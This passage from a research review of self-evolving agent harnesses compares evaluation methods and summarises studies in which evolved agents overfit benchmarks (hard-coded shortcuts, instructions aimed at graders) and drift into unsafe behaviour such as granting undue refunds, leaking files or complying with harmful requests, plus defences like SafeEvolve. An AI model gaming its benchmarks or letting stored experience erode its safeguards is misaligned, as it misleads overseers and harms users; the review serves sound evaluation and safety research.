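| HyperAgents, banking, MiniSWE | −6.3 |
| HyperAgents, banking, Codex | −6.6 |

Wang and colleagues give 95% intervals for their four estimates. Both intervals for AHE include zero, and both for HyperAgents are entirely below zero. Wang and colleagues interpret the negative values as a risk of interference, but duplication explains them at least as well. In HyperAgents' Codex agent, the new skills and the code that inserts advice give much of the same guidance, such as checking tools before use and formatting their inputs exactly. Each part alone reached about 37%, and so did the two together, so the duplicate advice added nothing but did little harm.

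In Space-X, by contrast, the rules tell the agent how to use the tools, so each makes the other more useful. A builder can expect a positive interaction when one part depends on another, as a skill depends on the tool it calls, and a negative one when two parts fix the same failure. The joint gain can still be useful when the interaction is negative, as in both RemoteEvolver rows.

One part can also help the evolver write another. When Cheng and colleagues let their system read lessons from earlier tool-writing, 51.0% of its new tools for GAIA passed their tests on the first attempt, compared with 32.7% without the lessons. Removing these lessons cut the GAIA score by 8.8 points.

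Wang and colleagues also tested whether general advice worked as well as the evolved edits. They added a short reminder to the starting harnesses, telling the agent to inspect its tools and verify its results. This changed average success by +0.4 and −1.7 points on banking and by 0 and −4.2 on Terminal-Bench 2. Fifteen of the 16 evolved parts did better than the matching reminder, but in the Codex runs the reminder lowered the score, which made it easier to beat. Compared with the starting harness, 11 parts did better, one did the same and four did worse. The results still favour specific edits and suggest that the gains didn't come just from making the agent more careful.

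### Tasks gained and tasks lost

An agent's average success rate can rise even as it stops solving some tasks. Wang and colleagues counted a task as covered if the agent solved it at least once in eight attempts. All 16 final agents gained coverage of some tasks and lost coverage of others. HyperAgents' banking agent with MiniSWE raised average success by 5.2 points but lost coverage of 10 tasks while gaining 13.

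One GEPA run on Terminal-Bench 2 shows how this happens. In a database-repair task, the starting Codex agent's inspection destroyed the log it needed, and all eight attempts failed. The evolved agent copied the log first and succeeded seven times. In an image-rendering task, however, the evolved agent submitted a program that relied on a file in its own workspace. The program worked there but failed in the isolated test environment, and successes fell from six to one.

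Some of the turnover is probably chance. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If two identical agents each get eight attempts, there is a 2 × 0.57 × 0.43 ≈ 49% chance that only one of them solves the task, and half of those cases would count as losses. Comparing two sets of runs of the same starting agent would show how much turnover to expect without any edits.

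The gains were also uneven on the test tasks, which the evolver had not used. AHE gained about 4, 5, 8 and 3 points in the four settings, while HyperAgents gained about 0, 2, 3 and 3. HyperAgents' large improvements on banking therefore came mostly from tasks it had evolved on.

Wang and colleagues then tested the banking agents on τ²-Bench and the Terminal-Bench agents on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects. Average success rose in seven of the 16 cases and fell in nine, and the mean change was about zero. However, the Terminal-Bench agents solved a wider range of DeepSWE tasks in seven of eight cases.

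RemoteEvolver's agents also forgot how to do some tasks. In the version with both kinds of edit and missing tools, the agent failed 23% of the Earth-Bench tasks it had solved at the previous checkpoint, and 46% of those on OpenEarthAgent-Bench. Xu and colleagues found that it sometimes called irrelevant new tools on simple tasks, or followed an old skill that didn't suit the new one.

### Which version to edit, and which to keep

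Most evolvers prefer to edit the version with the best score. To test whether that version also improves the most, Wang and colleagues took the final agents from all four methods and had A-Evolve's procedure write three new versions of each. They grouped the agents by benchmark and harness, and the highest-scoring agent did not improve the most in any of the four groups.

Luck may explain part of this, because an inflated starting score makes later gains look smaller. Still, the existing selection rules were unreliable. On banking, they picked the agent that would improve the most in 18% and 9% of cases, compared with 25% for a random choice. On Terminal-Bench 2, they did so in 60% and 56% of cases. With only four groups, it isn't clear whether the type of task caused this difference.

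The same paper tested a stricter acceptance rule on four saved versions from each of the 16 runs. A new version had to score higher on average than the current one, and its losses on individual tasks could average no more than 0.05. Separate tests then identified the best of the four versions in each run. The stricter rule kept that version in six of the 16 runs, while the methods' original rules kept it in 15. Three of the four methods keep every version that completes its evaluation, so the higher count doesn't show that the original rules are better at judging edits. In three runs, the best version was the unedited harness.

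The limit on losses was probably too tight for the amount of data. With 20 tasks and two attempts at each, a version could lose at most two successes in total, and gains on other tasks did not offset losses. If each attempt at ten of the tasks had a 50% chance of success, rerunning the same harness would lose an average of 0.375 successes per task by chance, or 3.75 over the ten. The rule would then reject most versions that had done no harm.

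### What the runs cost

The 16 runs cost between $723 and $2,373 each. GEPA's runs were the most expensive on both benchmarks, even though it needed far fewer attempts than reinforcement learning in its developers' tests. Of the 11 agents that improved their average success, eight cost more per attempt than the starting harness.

AHE's banking agent with MiniSWE cost more per attempt than the starting agent ($0.89 versus $0.78), but it succeeded more often, so the cost per success fell from $2.84 to $2.71. On Terminal-Bench 2, AHE's MiniSWE agent performed better than the starting agent, and the cost per attempt fell from $0.77 to $0.64. Those savings alone would cover the $853 evolution run after about 6,300 attempts.

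### AGE: the same permissions, a different procedure

Wang and colleagues used their findings to revise A-Evolve. The new version, Audit-Guided Evolution (AGE), may edit exactly the same parts of each harness but makes decisions differently:

- When several versions tie for the best validation score, it edits the one that has lost the fewest tasks compared with the starting harness.
- Its diagnosis separates what the trajectory shows from what the model infers.
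- Before editing, the evolver has to state the suspected cause, the new behaviour, when it should apply and what it might harm. It must also update anything that depends on the changed part.
- It accepts a version that scores higher than its parent, or one that scores the same and costs less to run.

With MiniSWE, AGE improved average success by 6.6 points on banking and 5.9 on Terminal-Bench 2. With Codex, the gains were 7.9 and 3.5 points. AGE had the highest score in all four settings, between 4 and 10 points above A-Evolve. Its runs cost an average of $1,174, slightly less than A-Evolve's, not counting the work of designing the revisions.

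AGE's lead over A-Evolve is the study's best evidence that procedure matters, because both have the same freedom to edit. It also makes it less clear that A-Evolve failed because of its strict acceptance rule, since AGE's rule is nearly as strict. Better diagnoses and more coherent edits may have made the difference, but Wang and colleagues tested all four changes together. They also designed AGE after analysing results on these benchmarks and ran it once in each setting, so its lead may shrink on new tasks.

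### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

The tests within single systems are limited because their developers designed each system for joint editing, so a restricted version may be worse than a method designed to edit one part. This doesn't seem to have mattered in at least one case. On SealQA with the 122-billion-parameter model, SkillSmith restricted to skills scored 29.3%, and EvoSkill, which only edits skills, scored 28.3%. In Mem2Evolve's comparison, however, Alita, a dedicated tool-writing method, scored 72.7% on GAIA, close to the full system's 76.3%, although it was further behind on average across all eight benchmarks.

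Comparing the scores of AHE, HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA can't isolate the effect of editing more parts. These separately designed methods can edit nearly the same parts, but they differ in how they diagnose problems, choose a parent and accept edits, and in their validation data.

A clean experiment would keep the solver, the evolver, the starting harness, the diagnosis procedure, the acceptance test and the budget the same, and change only which files the evolver may write. Space-X comes closest, but it reports one result for each version and doesn't separate prompts, skills, memory and control code. The experiment would also need:

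- several evolution runs for each version, because one run can't separate the effect of the permissions from luck;
- both a bare starting harness and a mature one, because missing tools favour tool edits;
- instructions suited to each restricted evolver, so that it doesn't waste rounds planning edits it can't make;
- a comparison with the best restricted evolver, chosen on validation tasks, because that is the realistic alternative to a unified one.

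The experiment would be expensive but not prohibitively so, at about $48,000 for one benchmark and one starting harness. It would take 25 runs, five for each version of the evolver (editing text, memory, tools, control code or everything). The estimate is based on AHE's costs in the banking setting with MiniSWE, where a run cost $1,235 and testing the final agent eight times on every task cost another $692.

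## Checking that the improvement is real

An evolved harness can outscore its seed without being better. The agent may have had more attempts, the harness may contain shortcuts that work only on the benchmark, or the agent may just solve the same tasks more consistently. Equal budgets, held-out tasks and scores over many attempts help tell these cases apart.

### Equal budgets

A search that tests five versions of a harness attempts every task five times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether it would be better to spend those attempts on simply trying each task again. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected edition of the benchmark with 89 tasks, and gave four methods five attempts per task:

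- *Parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts with the seed harness and keeps one.
- *Sequential refinement* also keeps the seed harness, but the agent reads a summary of its previous attempt before each new one.
- *Harness evolution* rewrites one shared harness after each round. The method was Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), without the component that looks up existing harnesses for the benchmark.
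- *Harness scaling* rewrites the harness separately for each task.

When the benchmark's test cases were available, the methods could learn from the results and return an attempt that passed. Otherwise the model had to judge its own work. The table gives averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Method | Without test cases | With test cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
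| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Without test cases, evolution did slightly worse than no evolution, and GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With double the budget for Opus 4.6, evolution (71.9%) still scored below parallel sampling (73.6%).

Parallel sampling with test cases returns any attempt that passes, so its 82.0% is effectively the seed harness's pass@5 rather than a single-attempt score. The closest equivalent for evolution is the share of tasks solved in at least one of its five rounds, which is 79.0%. By that measure evolution is only 3 points behind, but it still shows no benefit.

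Using test cases to pick the best candidate also requires an answer key at the time of use. A programmer with a failing unit test has one, but someone who asks for a market summary doesn't. Without the key, parallel sampling scored 4.1 points higher than the seed.

Parallel sampling also uses five attempts on every future task, while an evolved harness uses one. Five rounds of evolution on 89 tasks use 445 attempts. For N later tasks, evolution therefore uses 445 + N attempts in total and sampling uses 5N, so evolution uses fewer once N reaches 112. A longer search raises this threshold. *Task-CoEvolve* reports that a full search on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with GPT-5.6 Luna took 22 hours and 2.9 billion input tokens. At about 3.2 million tokens per attempt, that is roughly 900 attempts, which puts the threshold at about 225 tasks. In *MESH-Harness* (2026), the search cost about $165 over four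 workloads, while running the chosen harnesses on the test tasks cost about $2.

This argument for evolution is sound, but it assumes that the evolved harness will do better on later tasks.

### Held-out tasks

To test that assumption, Wang and colleagues evolved the harness on 45 of the 89 tasks, used 10 to choose the best version and tested it on the other 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. This split is stricter than the one in Self-Harness, which used its "held-out" tasks to help decide which edits to keep.

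The test is small. If each model attempted each task twice, the change in the average has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points, so a gain of ten points is very unlikely but a gain of four is still possible. Ten validation tasks are also too few to choose reliably between versions. AHE's developers used ten rounds with two attempts per task, rather than five rounds with one, although ten rounds with Opus 4.6 did no better here (63.0%, against 63.3% for the seed).

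The evolver's edits were mostly sensible. It told the agent to produce its output early and to copy fragile files before changing them, and it added code that stopped the agent from finishing without the required files. According to Wang and colleagues, a competent agent could rediscover within one attempt much of what the edits stored, and a core of hard tasks stayed unsolved.

Testing on held-out tasks from the same benchmark can miss some kinds of overfitting. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, used Meta-Harness to evolve a harness for a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on the household tasks of ALFWorld. The evolved harness solved every task used in the search without calling the model once. Its 503 lines of code contained a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found, along with fixed recipes, such as using the fridge to cool things. Other ALFWorld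 tasks follow the same templates, so this harness could do well on held-out tasks too and still be useless outside ALFWorld.

Ding and colleagues split a gain into parts by building two more harnesses. One is the seed with as much computation per task as the evolved harness uses, for example through repeated attempts and a majority vote. The other is the evolved harness with its shortcuts disabled. An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and a person checks its proposals. If S is the score on the search tasks, then:

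overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved without shortcuts)

extra computation = S(seed with more computation) − S(seed)

remainder = S(evolved without shortcuts) − S(seed with more computation)

Suppose the seed harness scores 40 and the evolved harness scores 70. If the evolved harness drops to 55 without its shortcuts, 15 of the 30 points gained came from overfitting. If the seed reaches 46 with more computation, another 6 came from extra computation, which leaves 9 points that neither explains.

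Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and method with significant gains, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. Thirteen of the 21 used ALFWorld or the mathematics benchmark LiveMath, where shortcuts were easy to find (in LiveMath, the same answer choice was often correct). In all five cases on SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain remained after subtracting both effects. But in two of those five, the evolved harness did worse than the seed harness on held-out tasks, so even a large remaining gain doesn't prove that a harness will generalise.

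### Rewriting the harness during a game

Terminal-Bench may be a bad place to look for gains from a better harness. Wang and colleagues point out that a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve there, so they also tried long games with unfamiliar rules, plenty of room for improvement and detailed feedback.

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goal of a game by playing it. The score for each level depends on the squared ratio of human actions to agent actions, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. The agents started from VISTA, a strong harness for these games, with its memory switched off. The table shows average scores on 25 games, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game.

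| What the agent could rewrite while playing | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and event-triggered code | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Rewriting the whole harness raised both models' scores by about 80% and clearly beat rewriting only the memory. In one game, Terra completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions when it could edit only its memory. With all edits allowed, it wrote a tool for matching symbols in the image and finished all six levels in 256 actions. Results varied a lot between games, though. In another game, Terra scored 31.8 with only memory edits and 5.5 with all edits.

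Agents had 12 hours to play each of five EdgeBench games, including the dungeon game NetHack. Harness edits raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4, an overall gain of about 11%.

In both experiments, the agent rewrote its harness for the game it was playing. These are good results for adapting to one long task, but they don't show that a harness evolved on some games helps with others. The tools were worth writing because the tasks were long. Opus wrote about 11 tools per ARC-AGI-3 game and called them 132 times.

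The advantage may also be temporary. VISTA's developers report that the newer Opus 5 gets perfect scores on all 25 games with memory edits alone, so extra tools can't raise its scores there.

### Reliability and reach

A higher pass@1 can mean that the agent solves more tasks, or that it solves the same ones more often. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first expansion and the second elicitation, and they separate them by making up to 128 attempts at each task. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed is

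1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one success in four attempts, the estimate for k = 2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%. Averaging over tasks gives pass@k.

Meta-Harness used Claude Opus 5 to evolve harnesses. The experiment compared a 20-billion-parameter model with a 120-billion-parameter model from the same family on 100 test cases from LawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark.

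| Model and harness | pass@1 | pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, starting harness | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, evolved harness | 44.0% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, starting harness | 28.0% | 60% |

With one attempt (pass@1), the small model with the evolved harness led the large model by 16 points. The lead disappeared at 11 attempts, and at 64 the small model trailed by 4 points. With the evolved harness, the small model could solve seven cases that it couldn't solve with its starting harness, but it could no longer solve four others. The 49 cases it could solve with either harness accounted for 21 of the 25 points it gained at pass@1.

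Some of this shrinkage is arithmetic, because an agent that solves a task only 5% of the time already has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. For a product that gives one answer, the gain that matters is at pass@1. Succeeding at least once in many attempts matters more when a program can check them, or when the system learns from its rare successes.

The evolved harnesses did less well on hard tasks than expected from their overall scores. On the hard questions in HotpotQA, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a pass@128 of 70.7% with its starting harness and 70.7% to 73.2% with the evolved ones. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 78.0%. These percentages fit a set of 41 questions, so the gap to the larger model is only two or three questions. When Kim and colleagues gave hard questions more weight during evolution, pass@1 on them rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost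 level with the larger model, but pass@128 stayed at 73.2%.

AppWorld gives better evidence that the range of tasks the agent can solve expanded. On its hard tasks, pass@128 rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. However, the same model matched the best of these results with the starting harness and a higher reasoning-effort setting.

A harness can help an agent solve more problems by finding evidence that the agent would otherwise never see. One HotpotQA question depended on finding the producer of the film *Blow Out*, George Litto. The starting harness repeated the original question as its second search and never found the article on Litto in 128 attempts. The evolved harness searched for the name it had just found, retrieved the article in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122. A harness can find less new evidence in tasks like LawBench, where it can only rearrange a fixed set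 of examples.

The evolved text-classification harness also transferred badly. On three new datasets, its pass@64 was 6 to 11 points below the starting harness's. The evolved harness chose a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels, and one prompt allowed several labels at once. That prompt suits legal cases with several charges, but the harness also used it for bank queries that needed exactly one label.

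### Evolving a harness that transfers

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) restricts edits to prevent overfitting. The evolver may not mention any task, test or private function from the evolution set, and it must write general criteria and say when they apply. The solver also reports where the harness hindered it, and the system discards complaints that the trajectory doesn't support. In each round, one version changes only the code (tools, middleware and subagents) and another only the guidance (prompt, tool descriptions, skills and memory). The system then adds compatible edits from the weaker version to the stronger one.

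They evolved the harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 450, with GPT-5.4 in every role and its extended reasoning switched off.

| Version | Evolution tasks | Held-out tasks | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | 54.0% | 51.6% | 0 |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% | 20 |
| Rules on edits only | 62.0% | 58.4% | 2 |
| Rules and solver's reports | 66.0% | 55.8% | 12 |
| Full system | 66.0% | 60.4% | 5 |

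AHE gained 9 points on the evolution tasks but only 3 on the held-out tasks. Adding the solver's reports raised the score on the evolution tasks but lowered it on the held-out ones. The full system's gain of 8.8 points on the held-out tasks is too large to attribute to chance, but its lead over AHE is less certain. The harness also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's held-out score from 70.2% to 73.6% without further evolution. But all the tasks come from the same twelve software projects, so the experiment doesn't show how well the harness would work on a new one.

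Another way to discourage narrow edits is to evolve on several benchmarks at once. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, each of five rounds used new tasks from five benchmarks covering terminal work, software repair, office documents, bank customer service and everyday apps. On held-out tasks, GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points (95% interval 1.4 to 9.1) and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0 (1.5 to 8.6). Three separate evolution runs with Sol ended within a point of each other.

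On five benchmarks not used in the evolution, Sol's average rose by 12.5 points, but nearly all of that came from one web-research benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus. The 49-line seed put the full output of every command into the context, and 65 runs failed because the output was too long. The evolved harness shortened long outputs. With it, Sol answered 57 of those 65 questions correctly, and its score rose from 34% to 90%. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance.

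Mixing benchmarks didn't protect weak evolvers. GPT-5.6 Luna ended 9.2 points below the seed. It had written code that deleted old messages, including the user's requests, to save space. This made runs longer, which it attributed to the agent repeating useless attempts, so it deleted even more. Nothing stopped this because the system accepted any version that ran.

*EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests three models in two harnesses across four kinds of work, for 24 combinations. Each of its 267 test tasks shares at least one reusable procedure, such as a debugging routine, with one of 528 training tasks, so agents have something to transfer. No task appears in both sets.

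| Method | Average change for each model, in points | Combinations with a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memento, which retrieves past cases | −2.4, +1.5, −0.7 | 7 |
| ReasoningBank | +3.6, +2.4, +0.4 | 6 |
| GEPA | +1.2, +3.5, +5.7 | 4 |
| Reference skills | +7.5, +10.5, +5.8 | 0 |

Many of the losses are within the noise, but Memento's worst loss was 36.3 points. The reference skills came from the training tasks, and the benchmark's labels determined which skills the agent received, so nobody could deploy this method as it stands. The result does show that the training tasks contained useful lessons, which the automatic methods either failed to extract or retrieved for the wrong task.

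### Benchmarks for self-improvement

Several newer benchmarks score the evolver instead of the solver. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, keep the test tasks on a separate server that the evolver can't reach, and limit how often it can evaluate a harness. They report the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

g = (final score − seed score) / (1 − seed score)

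A rise from 60% to 70% gives g = 0.25, and a rise from 20% to 30% gives 0.125. With a common coding harness, Claude Opus 5 achieved 0.63 on OfficeQA, 0.48 on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.29 on Terminal-Bench. Ursekar and colleagues scored the same harness twice to measure the noise, and they treat differences of less than about 0.05 as unresolved. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Terra's 0.02 on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.04 on Terminal-Bench are too small to count as improvements.

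Other benchmarks follow an agent over time. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) freezes the artifacts at successive checkpoints and measures one capability at a time on held-out episodes. The evolvers often wrote candidates with large held-out gains but selected worse ones. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) uses streams of linked tasks and finds that updating the stored state doesn't necessarily help later in the stream. *GDPevo* (2026) has 240 business tasks in 24 groups, and its developers can generate new tasks automatically as the old ones become public.

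In *Evo-Bench*, Huang and colleagues also let Qwen3.7-Max evolve a harness for a different solver, GLM-5.2. The overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general agent tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

### Why the results disagree

Wang and colleagues found no held-out gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but in the multi-benchmark study, scores on 29 held-out tasks from that benchmark rose from 66.7% to 84.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 50.6% to 63.2% for GLM-5.3.

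The starting harness is probably one reason. The 49-line seed didn't limit how long commands ran or how much they output, and it couldn't shorten a long conversation. Wang and colleagues' seed was also minimal, but its shell did have a time limit. Almost all of Sol's gain across the five benchmarks came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out, and the share of wrong answers did not fall. An evolver that starts from a mature harness can't make the same gain. The evolvers were also newer models, so the seed may not explain the whole difference.

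*VERSE* repeats two conditions for an informative study: the solver must still have room to improve, and its performance must depend strongly on the harness. HarnessCompass switched off extended reasoning, which left GPT-5.4 failing almost half its tasks. Wang and colleagues used high reasoning effort, and many of the remaining failures may have been impossible for any harness to fix.

Feedback is the other likely reason. In a game, progress is visible every few moves, so the agent can tell quickly whether a new tool helps. A Terminal-Bench task ends with a pass or a failure after a long run, and the evolver has to guess which of many steps mattered. When the model had only its own judgement as feedback, evolution with GPT-5.4 lowered the score.

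### A checklist for a claimed gain

1. Look at the seed harness. If it lacks time limits or crashes on long outputs, compare the evolved harness with a mature one running the same model.
2. Count the attempts. Ask for the seed's score with the same number of attempts per task, and check whether the method used test cases to pick the answer.
3. List every task that influenced the harness, including those that only helped to choose a version. The score should come from other tasks, preferably with some from another benchmark.
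4. Compare the gain with the noise. Look for repeated attempts, a paired comparison like HarnessBank's, and more than one evolution run.
5. Find pass@k for the number of attempts that the product will really make, and look at hard tasks separately.
6. Ask which tasks got worse. In *Beneath the Surface*, every evolved agent stopped solving some tasks that its starting version could solve.
7. Read the edited files. Look for stored answers, facts about particular tasks, code that bypasses the model, and instructions written for the grader, like those that RRSI's developers found in a competing harness.
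8. Work out the running cost per task, then how many tasks it will take to repay the search.
9. Repeat the test with the model that will be used in practice, since a harness that helps one model can hurt another.

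## Running a self-editing agent safely over time

A real gain can still leave the agent less safe, because most task scores don't count the harm an edit causes. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 100 complaints, of which 30 deserve a refund. Customers who get a refund rate the agent 5 out of 5, and everyone else rates it 3. An agent that follows the shop's policy averages 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6. An agent that refunds everybody averages 5 but pays out 70 refunds that weren't due. If ratings are the score, the agent that refunds everybody will do better on an acceptance test, however many held-out complaints the test uses.

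An accurate memory entry can still mislead the solver. The entry "A refund ended the complaint" may be true but omit why the refund was due, for example because the kettle arrived broken. Retrieval matches the next complaint to this entry because both are complaints, and the solver offers a refund whether or not one is due. The customer is pleased, and the system stores another success.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, saw this happen in a simulation. They ran a service agent on Qwen2.5-72B for 100 rounds and tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its rate of unsafe answers stayed steady until round 60, then jumped. In the logs, they found that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The result illustrates the mechanism, but ten test queries are too few to measure how common it is.

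### Stored experience, tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues tested several kinds of self-editing separately. The results below all involve fixed weights, though they also found that models became less safe after training on tasks the models had generated themselves. In three rows, a higher figure after evolution means a less safe agent. The other two have no score from before evolution.

| What changed | What the test counted | Before | After | After, with a warning in the prompt |
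| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding strategies in memory | Harmful coding requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Past cases and ratings in memory | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools the agent wrote | Unsafe results on a later task | – | 65.5% | not tested |
| Tools from public code | Malicious projects accepted (Qwen3-235B) | – | 92.7% | 31.0% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

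The first row comes from a coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B, which distilled strategies from SWE-bench Verified over three rounds. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful software then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although the tasks it had worked on were ordinary bug fixes.

For the second row, the researchers wrote 40 sets of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. Because the researchers wrote the past cases themselves, the test shows how models react to a skewed memory but not how often memory becomes skewed.

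The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks and eight models. In one pair, an agent first wrote a tool for unpacking archives, then had to unpack one that might contain a file path leading outside the chosen folder. On average, the stored tool was flawed in 34.5% of cases. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check, so scanning the tool's code would miss nearly half of the unsafe results. An agent that writes new code every time might make similar mistakes, but a flaw in a stored tool carries over to every task that uses it.

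The workflow result is the hardest to anticipate, because nothing in the workflow's description would have worried a reviewer. A search over workflows for programming problems produced one that writes three answers and selects the best. The selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request may be the more dangerous one. In one case, it picked a program that actually contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

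### Studies that repeat or dispute the finding

The strongest support comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless tasks, then tested them on harmful requests. With Agent Workflow Memory, the share of harmful requests carried out rose by 2 to 14 percentage points for every model on all three benchmarks. Some of these changes are small enough to be noise, but all 21 were increases.

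The content of the memories seems to be responsible for the rise in unsafe behavior. With ReasoningBank, GPT-4o's rate of carrying out harmful web tasks rose from 37% to 51%. With extra instructions of the same length in place of the memories, the rate was 38%. Harmless tasks never require a refusal, so notes from them describe how to proceed but not when to stop. Fixed formatting errors explain another part of the rise. In 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases on the household benchmark, the memory had mainly corrected an error that used to prevent the agent from acting at all.

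Storing refusals as well kept the agent safer, but it then completed fewer harmless tasks.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills an agent saves during malicious tasks can cause harm in later, harmless ones. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends local settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent follows the saved skill and leaks the file. The experiment alternated malicious and harmless tasks, then gave the agent three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the skill library. All 21 combinations of agent and evolution method wrote unsafe skills, and 15 of them did harm in the new session.

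When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues' results are compatible with this because they come from testing the evolved agents on harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues used harmless ones. Together, the results suggest that harmless experience makes an agent more willing to carry out a harmful request, but that an agent seldom does harm on a harmless request unless it has learned from a harmful one. The refund agent, for example, learned from a single unreasonable customer's request and a high rating.

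Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, found harm without any attacker when they compared evolved and unevolved copies of a simulated personal assistant on the same tasks. In 720 final tests, evolution raised the completion rate from 35.7% to 47.2%, but it also raised the safety failure rate from 0% to 43.9%. Part of this gap comes from how the tasks were chosen, because an automated search had looked for ones that only the evolved agent would fail. Across all 3,435 candidate tasks, the safety failure rate was 32.2% for evolved agents and 24.2% for unevolved ones, a much smaller but still clear difference. Edits to tools and skills caused the most failures in the final tests. For example, one new tool hid private details only when the caller requested it.

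Newer models differ in how they respond to skewed memories. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) applied Shao and colleagues' memory test to 11 models. Both studies probably come from the same laboratory, in which case this isn't an independent replication. Ten models gave more unsafe responses with the skewed memories, and GPT-5.2's rate rose from 0% to 100% on the service cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields, with or without the skewed memories.

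In the same report, however, one agent's edits made models more resistant to attack. Agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite their own core instructions. The researchers then gave four models the instructions that one agent had rewritten and tried 30 attacks with hidden commands. Between one and six fewer attacks succeeded on each model. The agent had apparently become more cautious because many popular posts on the site were about security. Self-editing can therefore make an agent safer or less safe, depending on the experience it learns from.

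### Checking an artifact when it is stored and when it is used

An artifact that is harmless in the context where the agent wrote it can cause harm in another. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore argues for checking an update when the system stores it and again when the agent reuses it.

In Mao and colleagues' SafeEvolve, a critic marks the unsafe passages in each skill the evolver proposes, and another model may delete or narrow them but not add text. The system later ranks skills by usefulness and risk, and retires those that repeatedly appear in harmful runs. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a set of harmless tasks. Otherwise it quarantines the original skill, which an engineer can restore.

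The table shows results in the new session, averaged over two evolution methods. "Usefulness only" keeps SafeEvolve's machinery but ignores safety, and SecureClaw is a separate security tool based on fixed rules.

| Protection | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm done | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
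| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Each row covers 150 runs, so the last three rows differ by only one or two harmful runs. SafeEvolve is clearly best at keeping unsafe skills out of retrieval, but the rule-based tool prevented about as much harm and left the agent more useful. Even ordinary upkeep, which removes skills that don't help, prevented more than half of the harm.

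Warnings in the prompt are less dependable. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tested nine models with misleading memories, found that correcting the memory worked better than adding safety instructions. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a warning about outside code cut Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of malicious projects from 95.0% to 2.7%, but Kimi K2's only from 88.2% to 86.8%.

### Guardrail tools that accumulate

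Protective code can evolve too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, present EVOLVE, which builds a library of guardrail tools, functions that check an agent's planned actions before it carries them out:

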